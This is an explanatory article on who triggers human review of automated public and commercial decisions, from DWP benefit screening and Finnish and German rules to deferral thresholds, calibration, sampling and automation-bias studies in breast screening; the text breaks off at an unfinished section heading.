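# Who starts human review of an automated decision: the overseer or the affected person

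## What human review of an automated decision is and who can start it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes by applying fixed rules or running a model trained on past cases. Public agencies use automated decisions to award benefits and assess taxes, and companies use them to grant credit and screen job applications. In a human review, someone with the power to change the outcome examines an individual decision, before or after it takes effect. The best-known European rule on the subject, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human had a meaningful part. For many of the solely automated decisions it permits, it gives the affected person a right to human intervention.

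Agencies automate decisions largely so that staff need not work through every case, so something, called the trigger, has to select the cases a human will see. In overseer-initiated review, a law, a rule, a score, a random draw or an overseer selects the case without anyone having asked for a review. An overseer is a person the organisation has assigned to watch the system and intervene. In review on request, the affected person, whom the decision is about, or someone acting for them asks for the review.

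### One application, from data to outcome

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how it screens the requests for fraud.

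When a claimant requests an advance, a machine-learning model that DWP trained on the outcomes of earlier advances uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the probability is above a threshold, the system treats the request as high risk and refers it to a DWP employee. Payment stays on hold until the employee has dealt with the referral, according to the BBC's 2023 news report *Universal Credit*. If the employee reviews the available information and refuses the request, the claimant can appeal, as with any other payment decision, or ask for an advance again.

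If the score had fallen below the threshold and no other fraud check had caught the request, the department would have approved it automatically. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions, which is consistent with this process only if an automatic approval does not count as a decision.

A human could enter this sequence at several points:

- Before any request arrives, people choose the data and set the threshold. They shape every later outcome but examine nobody's case.
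- While the claimant fills in the form, a text box or a code could send the request to an official. DWP describes nothing of the kind for advances, though German tax forms have such a code.
- Between the score and the payment, an employee can examine the request. DWP places its reviewer here.
- Once the outcome has taken effect, the claimant can appeal, or the department can pull out settled cases and check them.

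Some agencies issue automated decisions that no employee sees beforehand. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, includes in its list of such decisions refusing social assistance to a customer who has not submitted bank statements, provided that nothing else rules out automated processing. The refusal comes with a notice that it was automated and instructions for an appeal, and the customer then has to take the next step.

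Reviewing a case differs from working on the system as a whole. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts or changes a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Retraining may prevent the same error for future applicants, but it doesn't help the claimant the department has already refused unless someone also reopens the old files.

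### Why a machine's flag is the organisation's choice

An automated system hands a case to a human only if somebody has built it to do so, so the software that picked out the request for an advance did not start the review on its own. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that automated systems will pass unusual cases to humans. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may decide a case anyway if it lacks an explicit mechanism for deferral, which means handing the case to a human instead of deciding it.

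Finnish law makes it unusually clear that people write the rules that send a case to human review. An authority may automate decisions only under processing rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance, and the rules must cover the stage at which a human steps in. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) applies this to the statements on which a jobseeker's unemployment benefit depends. The agency's selection criteria send a case to an official when, for example, the information the jobseeker declared conflicts with other information the authorities hold. The agency chose that criterion after analysing the risks itself, and it could have chosen a looser one. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a smaller tool that works on the same principle. It searches claimants' messages for certain words and phrases, weights them, and marks a message as urgent when the weight passes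 "the chosen threshold". If the department raised the threshold, the tool would mark fewer of the same messages as urgent.

For this reason, a review triggered by a machine's flag counts as overseer-initiated. So does a review of randomly selected cases, such as the control group of requests that DWP mixes in with the high-risk ones.

One Finnish rule is harder to classify. If a jobseeker has the opportunity to be heard before the decision and volunteers a statement, the statement goes to an official. The agency wrote the rule, but the jobseeker triggers it, perhaps without meaning to ask for a human. The rule seems closest to review on request, because the affected person's action determines whether the case gets human attention.

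### When the review happens and who carries it out

Who starts a review does not determine when it happens. Whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect matters more than how many hours or days pass. A weekly check of decisions the agency has not yet released still happens before they take effect, while a check five minutes after a payment has stopped is too late to prevent the stop.

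Overseers review cases both before and after an automated decision takes effect. The DWP employee examines a flagged request before any money is paid. KEHA Centre's quality control staff monitor afterwards whether automated resolutions were correct, and follow a plan for corrective action when they find an error.

Requests can also come before or after the decision, though those made afterward are more familiar. For example, the Finnish Centre for Pensions automatically issues some A1 certificates, which show which country's social security covers a person working abroad. According to the Centre's *automated processing*, the recipient can demand a correction free of charge, and a human always handles the claim.

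German taxpayers can request human review before a decision is made, on the tax return itself. Grant Thornton's *New codes in tax return forms* explains that entering code 500 on the 2026 forms takes the return out of automated processing. The taxpayer also picks a reason, such as wanting tax staff to examine the facts in depth. According to the form, processing may then take longer. For student aid, Kela's software may issue a proposed decision that becomes final unless the recipient requests a review. The student can therefore read the proposed outcome before deciding whether to object, whereas the German taxpayer has to choose without knowing what the software would have decided.

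Who carries out the review is a further choice. A Finnish jobseeker who disputes an automated employment statement can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. The jobseeker cannot appeal the statement directly but can appeal the benefit decision based on it, first to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then to the Insurance Court. Finnish law allows an authority to automate a decision about a natural person only if that person can seek full correction from the authority itself, or from another under the same data controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used). A right to go to court does not meet this condition on its own. The condition does not apply when the automated decision simply approves the person's claim.

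### In the loop, on the loop, on request

Much of the literature describes these arrangements by a human's position relative to a "loop". Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, use these terms to sort the human interventions in Article 22. A human in the loop takes part before the decision takes effect, while a "human on request" intervenes afterwards if the affected person asks. In their two examples, taken from a 2020 European Commission white paper, only a human may refuse an application for social security benefits, but an AI system may refuse a credit card application if human review is possible afterwards.

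Lazcoz and de Hert also call the human on request "out of the loop". That label can confuse readers, since other writers reserve it for processes with no human involvement. "On request" is clearer, and it is the only one of these terms that identifies who starts the review.

"On the loop" usually describes a supervisor who watches a system run and can step in. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to replace this spatial picture with a causal test: whether the process could still produce an effective decision without the human. If it could not, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If it could, but the human can prevent or change the result, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. A system that waits for an official's approval has a gate, while one that proceeds unless the official vetoes within a limited time has a switch, even if the official sits at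 the same desk and reads the same screen.

By this test, the DWP employee is a gate for flagged advance requests, because nothing happens until the employee decides. Other requests have no gate. A reviewer who reverses a refusal after it has taken effect fits the scheme less well, because Baum and Laux concentrate on a system's operation. The after-the-fact supervision they describe is meant to improve future decisions, while a claimant who asks for review wants the decision in their own case changed.

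An official who must click "approve" on every case is in the loop by definition, but may approve them all without examining them. Baum and Laux argue that this role alone does not make the official an overseer. They reserve that word for someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. The approving official is part of the decision process and may lack the critical distance to judge it. This conclusion follows partly from their definitions, which treat oversight as external to the decision chain. They also accept that one person can hold both roles, though this creates conflicts. Still, their argument gives a reason not to count a compulsory click on every case as proof that every case was reviewed.

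### Two kinds of error, and what each party knows

A decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrongly adverse decision denies someone something they should have had, as when the department refuses an advance to an honest claimant. A wrongly favourable decision grants someone something they should not have had, as when the department pays a fraudster. These terms are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings swap depending on whether the system looks for fraud or for eligibility.

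Review requested by the affected person is less likely to catch mistaken approvals than review started by an overseer. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that an organisation relying on people to contest decisions will probably review only wrongful denials, because nobody has an incentive to challenge a decision in their own favour. Lazcoz and de Hert take up the point as a weakness of review on request. The Finnish exemption for approvals follows the same incentive, since a person who got what they asked for needs no remedy. However, someone other than the recipient will have to find any approvals made by mistake.

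Overseers can look for both kinds of error, but what they find depends on what they can see. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing a system needs, among other things, the power to make a relevant difference and "epistemic access", or enough knowledge of the situation to tell what to do and when. The organisation has that power, and its knowledge is broad because it holds the scores and can compare thousands of cases. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), found that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from the comparison group, while staff confirmed a smaller share of those flags. No single claimant could have noticed that pattern. DWP decided to retrain the model.

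The individual reviewer may know much less than the organisation does. DWP does not tell the employee who examines a request what its risk rating is or that a model sent it, so that neither fact influences the employee's judgment. The department also lacks some information. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

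A more serious gap is that DWP's analysis counts a flag as correct whenever an employee refuses the flagged request, even if the refusal was wrong. Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that staff refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. If some of those claimants were honest, they would know that refusing them was a mistake, but the statistics would count it as a success.

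The affected person has detailed knowledge of a narrow set of facts, such as what they earned last month, why a bank statement is missing, or which record belongs to somebody else. Software can detect traces of some of this. EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a human when income records conflict with declared income or when hardship is undocumented. The first alert is feasible because both figures are in the file. It is hard to see how the second could work unless the applicant speaks up, because undocumented hardship is not in the data.

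People need to know there is something to contest before they can ask for human review. Those refused a benefit usually know the result but seldom know the score, the threshold or how the system treated others like them. As the EDPS points out, they may not even know that software was involved. Someone who believes an official has already weighed the case has less reason to ask for an official to review it.

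## How an overseer selects cases for review

An organisation that reviews automated decisions without waiting for complaints has to choose which ones its staff will check. It can review every case in a class, such as all refusals, or only cases where the model's confidence falls below a threshold. It can also select cases with conflicting or unusual data, draw cases at random, or rely on an overseer to notice that something is wrong. It can use several of these methods at once.

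### Every case in a class

The simplest rule selects cases by their type or proposed outcome. An agency might let software approve applications but require an employee to confirm every refusal. This rule does not depend on estimates of how likely an error is, so a bad estimate cannot prevent a refusal from being reviewed.

The rule misses cases outside the class. If staff see only refusals, they miss mistaken approvals. They also miss awards that are too low, because the software records these as approvals even though the applicant has lost money.

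The other difficulty is volume. The EDPS considers it often impractical for a human to review every automated decision in high-volume work such as welfare. Reviewing 50,000 refusals a year at half an hour each would take 25,000 hours, or the work of about 15 full-time employees. An agency with three full-time reviewers could spend about six minutes on each refusal.

If an organisation requires staff to review every automated decision, they may approve decisions without properly checking them. One example given by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is Robodebt, which Australia's social security agency used between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets prioritised the number of notices issued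 over accuracy.

### A threshold on the model's confidence

Many models produce a probability along with each output. The organisation can send a case to a reviewer whenever the chance of an error is high enough to justify reviewing it.

Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong, L the loss if the error stands, d the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L on errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

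c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a review costs €20, an error costs €400 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. Review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20 / (0.7 × 400), or about 7%. For a refusal with a 10% chance of being wrong, review saves €28 on average and costs €20. At 5% it saves only €14, so the overseer sends the refusal out without review.

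The threshold depends on all of these numbers. It doubles to about 14% if hurried reviewers catch only 35% of errors, and drops to 0.7% if an error costs €4,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same kind of condition for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best when errors have different consequences.

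That version of the condition uses the total chance of an error remaining after review, so unlike the simpler formula, it can also cover errors that the reviewer introduces. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions, and each of these errors also costs €400, the threshold in the example rises from 7% to almost 10%.

L, the loss from a wrong decision, is probably the hardest number to choose, because the organisation doesn't bear all of that loss. When an agency wrongly refuses a €400 payment, it saves €400, but the applicant may be unable to pay the rent. An agency that counted only its own losses would find hardly any refusals worth reviewing. Wrong refusals and wrong approvals also do different amounts of harm, so refusals and approvals need separate thresholds.

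The method works well when the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes software that classifies academic peer reviews as human-written, AI-refined or AI-generated. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. At a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews automatically with 94.7% accuracy and left the rest for people to check.

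### When reviewers can take only so many cases

The formula assumes that another review is always available for €20, but a team has a fixed number of hours. If 900 cases pass the threshold and staff can review only 200, the organisation has to rank them, most naturally by expected saving (p × d × L) divided by the cost of the review.

Ranking cases only by p, the chance that the decision is wrong, would put them in a different order. Suppose one refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the records are so poor that a reviewer would have only a 10% chance of correcting an error. Reviewing it saves €16 on average. Another refusal has a 15% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer would have a 90% chance of catching the error by looking at a payslip. Reviewing that one saves €54 on average, so it should go first even though its p is lower.

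*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of selecting cases for review, using 720 answers to questions about financial and scientific documents. Half of the answers were wrong, and the review budget covered 144. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as ranking by risk, correctability and severity together. However, the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by the combined ranking, but only about 43 of those selected by risk alone. The researchers, who work at the company Tynapse, planted the errors and assigned correctability by error type instead of observing human reviewers, so the size of the gain may be different in a benefits office.

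In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by error type, however, the combined ranking never selected answers that overstated the scope of the evidence, because those were hard to repair. In decisions about people, the equivalent would be applicants with complicated circumstances, whose files take the longest to sort out. A queue ordered by expected savings could leave them unreviewed month after month unless the agency set aside time for them.

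A backlog also affects which cases should go to review, because each case added to the queue makes others wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy in their model still uses a threshold, but the threshold depends on the length of the queue. Once the queue is full, the system decides every case itself. Of two people with identical files, one could therefore get human review and the other not, depending on how long the queue was when each applied. That may be an efficient use of reviewers' time, but an agency would find it hard to explain to the person who didn't get a review.

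### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine leave some items unclassified comes from character recognition, where C. K. Chow proposed it in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for when to do this and the general relation between errors and rejections. "Reject" here means leaving an item unclassified, not refusing an applicant.

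*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains Chow's rule, which rejects an item when the probability of its most likely answer is below a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the accepted answers but more items for someone else to handle. If correct answers cost nothing, the machine should reject an item when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a rejection costs €20 and an error costs €400, that limit is 5%, the same as the review formula gives when the reviewer catches every error (d = 1). For a yes-or-no decision, the software would then decide only when the probability of "eligible" was above 95% or below 5%.

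Chow's rule considers how likely the machine is to be wrong, but not whether the human would do better. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds the human to the comparison. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard method:

1. Developers collect past cases, with the correct outcome and a human expert's decision for each.
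2. They train a classifier, which predicts the outcome, together with a rule for handing cases over. The training penalises the classifier's mistakes on cases the system keeps and the expert's mistakes on cases it defers.
3. In use, the system defers a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

In a common version, "defer" is an extra output beside "approve" and "refuse". Training raises the score of the correct outcome in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" in cases the expert got right. For a new case, the system chooses the output with the highest score. If the classifier is 80% likely to be right and the expert 75%, the system decides the case itself despite the doubt, but if the figures are 90% and 97%, it defers.

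Training the classifier together with the part that selects cases for review lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that this requires an algorithm designed for the particular combination, while developers can add a threshold to an existing model. An agency that bought its model from a supplier may only be able to add a threshold.

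The standard method also leaves out the cost of review, so it defers even when the human is only slightly better. With the costs used above, deferral is worthwhile only if the human's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher, since €20 is 5% of €400.

More fundamentally, the method works only if the agency knows the correct outcome independently of what the human decided, and benefits agencies often don't. A system trained on records like DWP's, which count every refusal of a flagged request as correct, would treat the agency's employees as infallible and defer to them far too often.

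Most of this research still involves one model, one human and a rule learned from past data, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). Experiments on decisions about people are scarce. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) comes close, using synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which are fraudulent.

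Recent methods allow for changes in reviewers' performance over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, count the cases each human has handled and set lower and upper limits on the workload. Mou and colleagues instead use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions. Their medical tests used simulated experts. When they replayed the real answers of three people labelling images, their method raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over standard learning to defer, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

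These methods send fewer cases to review when the reviewer is tired. The review formula has the same effect, because the threshold rises from 7% to 10% if d falls from 0.7 to 0.5 during a shift. This may improve average accuracy, but it also makes people whose cases arrive late in the day less likely to get human review. The organisation could give the reviewer a break instead.

Another current method, conformal prediction, lets the organisation choose an error rate directly. For each new case, the software tests every possible outcome against past cases with known outcomes and keeps the outcomes that don't look too unusual. If only "refuse" remains, the software refuses. If both "approve" and "refuse" remain, or neither does, a human decides.

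Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that the chosen error rate applies to all cases, not only those the software decides itself. Cases where both outcomes remain are included, though they cannot count as errors. Suppose the organisation picks 5%, both outcomes remain in half of all cases, and at least one outcome always remains. All the errors then fall in the other half, so the software is wrong in 10% of the cases it decides itself. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, which may stop being true when the benefit rules change.

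### Confident errors

An overseer who reviews only decisions below a confidence threshold will catch a wrong decision only if the model gave it a low probability of being right. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI assistants on legal cases and recorded their stated confidence, which averaged between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity AI in 15.0%, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. A law firm that checked only answers rated below 9 would have missed all of these errors.

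In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Calibration matters because the review formula uses the model's reported chance of error, p, without correcting it. If a badly calibrated model reports a 3% chance of error for a group of refusals and 12% of them are wrong, none of them reaches the 7% threshold for review, though all of them should.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each outcome.

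Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, shows that calibration can easily go wrong. Models predicted from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20 for GPT-5.5. The gap grew to about 46 points for both models when Saka combined their scores for individual paragraphs using a formula that assumed violations in about 90% of cases, although only 50% of the test cases were violations.

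The models' ability to rank cases by likelihood declined much less. An organisation that reviewed the 200 highest-ranked cases might have noticed little difference, but one that relied on a 7% threshold would have sent the wrong cases to review.

In Saka's tests on 1,000 cases, better calibration and separate limits for the two outcomes raised the share of would-be errors that reached a human from 72.1% to 96.3%, and the accuracy of the automatic decisions from 85.9% to 96.8%. But Saka's figures imply that the improved system decided only about one case in six on its own, down from about one in four, so part of the improvement came from sending more cases to humans. Saka is affiliated with the company JudicialMind.

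Even a perfectly calibrated model cannot identify which decisions need review when a relevant fact is missing from the file. Suppose 100 applicants have identical data, and the model refuses them all with 95% confidence. It is right about 95 of them, but the other five qualify because of something the form did not cover. The 5% chance of error is below the threshold for review, so all five wrong refusals go out unreviewed. Adjusting the model cannot separate those five from the rest, so someone has to add the missing fact.

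### Conflicts and unusual cases

Checks on the case data can catch some errors that a confidence score misses. A conflict rule compares two pieces of information and sends the case to a human when they conflict, as KEHA Centre's criteria do for jobseekers' declarations. An anomaly detector measures how much the whole file differs from the cases used to train the model.

Hendrickx and colleagues call a handover for this second reason "novelty rejection". They contrast it with "ambiguity rejection", in which the case is of a familiar kind but similar cases have had different outcomes. Many common models learn only the boundary between outcomes, not which kinds of file are rare. A model trained mostly on salaried employees might therefore give a very confident answer about a musician with twelve irregular payments a year. Developers can add a separate detector to almost any model to flag such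 files.

An outlier detector that works independently of the model has no information about where the model tends to be wrong. It flags unusual files that the model handles correctly and misses ordinary-looking files that the model gets wrong. It also sends people in unusual circumstances to review more often, which may mean more careful treatment or just a longer wait.

The EDPS warns against relying on systems to hand cases over to a human, because developers cannot foresee every situation and the systems are often poorly equipped to detect their own limits. Its welfare example, in which the software alerts a human to conflicting income records or undocumented hardship, describes how such systems should ideally work rather than how they do work.

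When data conflict, someone also has to investigate before a decision is made. Robodebt compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax office data, and discrepancies often resulted in debt notices. Those discrepancies could instead have prompted an employee to find out why the figures differed.

### What only a random sample can measure

Selecting cases at random is an inefficient way to find errors because it doesn't take into account whether a case looks suspicious. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer will open about 50 files for each error. But random selection shows how many errors the other rules miss.

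*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system that used two language models to match merchants to records and set aside 367 uncertain cases for human review. Another 46 cases had a matching record, but both models wrongly found no match. The system accepted those answers without adding the cases to the review queue, so a person checking the queue would not have found the errors.

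An overseer cannot estimate the error rate among unflagged cases from the flagged ones, because the system separated the two groups by how likely an error seemed. Suppose an agency draws 300 of its 10,000 unflagged decisions at random and finds six errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, or about 200 errors among the 10,000. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be between about 70 and 430. If reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the cases they check, the best estimate rises to almost 290.

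The draw can give some cases a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every unflagged case has some known chance. An agency could sample 1% of ordinary files and 10% of those from self-employed applicants, then count each error found among the ordinary files as 100 and each one among the self-employed as 10 when estimating the total. If an overseer instead picks "a few typical files", the chance of selecting each case is unknown.

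Without such a sample, a system that learns from its reviewers may never correct some of its mistakes. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) describes this problem on online platforms, where an algorithm learns only from the posts it has selected for human review. Saketos and colleagues show that if early reviews make a type of case look safer than it is, the system can stop sending that type to humans and so never receive the evidence that would correct the error. Their algorithm counters this by assuming low accuracy for each confidence level until it has enough reviews.

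The EDPS objects that sampling doesn't help people outside the sample, which is hard to answer. It also objects that sampling is inherently retrospective, so the harm may already have happened, but that depends on when the organisation draws the sample. DWP's random control group of advance requests suggests that an agency can sample cases before it pays. DWP's employees also don't know why they received a request, so they are more likely to examine the random ones as carefully as the others.

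### An overseer's own suspicion

An overseer may also open a case because something seems wrong, such as a letter that contradicts the file or the fourth refusal in a morning from the same small town. The overseer can notice problems that no developer anticipated, using clues that may not be in the data.

An overseer has to be paying attention to notice a case that needs review. Sterz and colleagues include self-control, which partly means the ability to stay attentive, among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that a job can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. An accurate system makes this worse, because nearly every file the overseer opens turns out to be fine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes the overseer even less likely to suspect an error.

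The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that a human cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, only whether its results look acceptable. So nobody will suspect a wrong refusal that looks like the correct ones.

Overseers also need time and permission to act. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they were overworked and had no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

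To keep operators alert, X-ray screening software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells operators whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could similarly give its staff prepared files that contain known errors. The share they caught would also let the agency measure d in the review formula, which it would otherwise have to guess.

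## How well overseers intervene when the choice is theirs

Researchers have measured how many errors reviewers catch in several kinds of work, most thoroughly in breast screening, where biopsies and cancer registries eventually show who was right. Few of these studies concern benefits or loans, but the research helps separate two questions that an agency's own statistics usually mix, which are whether the right cases reached a human and whether the human corrected them. The share of errors that review fixes is the share that reaches reviewers multiplied by the share of those that reviewers correct. If a rule sends 80% of the wrong decisions to reviewers and they correct half of those, review fixes 40% of the errors, and even a rule that sent them every wrong decision could raise that only to 50%.

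### Which scans get a second reader

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether software could choose which scans need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

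In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read the scans that scored 10. This is like a threshold rule an agency might use, except that a human read every scan. Scans that the software failed to score got the standard double reading.

Only 3,800 scans, or 7.2% of the AI group, scored 10. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in that group than in the other (61,248 against 109,692). They still found more cancers with AI support (338 against 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). The number of women they called back who turned out not to have cancer was nearly the same in both groups (772 against 765).

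Those figures don't show whether the single readers missed cancers. To find out, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The safer conclusion is that the programme cut its readings by almost half without a marked increase in missed cancers.

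Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is the strongest evidence that a risk score can direct human attention well, but it does not isolate the effect of selection. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, so the extra cancers may have been found more because of the marks than because of the second reader. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently and found only 4–5% more cancers. Results from ordinary practice in Germany are closer to MASAI's. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the PRAIM study of 463,094 participants found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate.

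The rule may be weak for invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of them in the AI group and 40 in the other group. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that such tumours get low risk scores. If they did, the AI would be confidently wrong, and only one radiologist would read the scan, with a reassuring score beside it.

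The researchers showed the radiologists the score, hoping they would look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. There is some reason to expect this, because people tend to miss more of what they are searching for as it gets rarer, as the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). DWP made the opposite choice when it hid the risk rating from employees examining requests for advances. Both choices can be sensible, because a radiologist who trusts a high score too much sends a woman for further tests that will probably show she is healthy, while an employee who does so refuses an honest claimant, and no later test corrects the refusal.

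MASAI also contains some evidence that radiologists will overrule the software when it flags a scan. The software put a special flag on the riskiest scans, roughly 1% of the total, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women flagged. Recalling all of them would have brought back about 400 more women for tests, on top of the 1,110 who were recalled. This result doesn't show whether radiologists would notice a cancer the software had missed.

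### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on that question, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

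| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the software's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the scans wrong. An organisation that checked its reviewers only on cases the software got right would therefore not discover which of them could correct its mistakes.

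The experiment was small, and it compared different scans instead of the same scans with and without a suggestion. If the 12 scans with wrong suggestions were harder to begin with, automation bias does not explain the whole gap. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists more trusting than they would be at work.

A follow-up published in *Radiology* in July 2026 dealt with the first problem by having the same people read the same scans twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less intently at those scans. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience,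 according to *Automation bias in action*, the research team's conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

In the earlier benefit-refusal example, a fall that large would cut the expected saving from a review by almost half, only because the software's answer was on the screen.

By contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy scans that the software had wrongly marked. In one example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her scan unaided, but only two did after seeing the software's three marks. Those marks had low suspicion scores, of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by then, since they all did the unaided reading first.

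The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed, many more than a radiologist would see in ordinary screening. This makes the effect easier to measure but doesn't show how large it would be where such misses are rare. In another study, in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used scans from 150 women, half of them with cancer, nevertheless found that radiologists were more accurate on average with AI than without it. This is compatible with the earlier results because gains on the many scans the software reads correctly can outweigh losses on the few it gets wrong. But average accuracy is a poor measure of review. If software is right in 95% of cases, a reviewer who always agrees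 with it will also be right in 95% and will correct nothing. Someone whom the software has wrongly refused depends on how well reviewers do in the other 5%.

### Professionals overseeing hiring and lending recommendations

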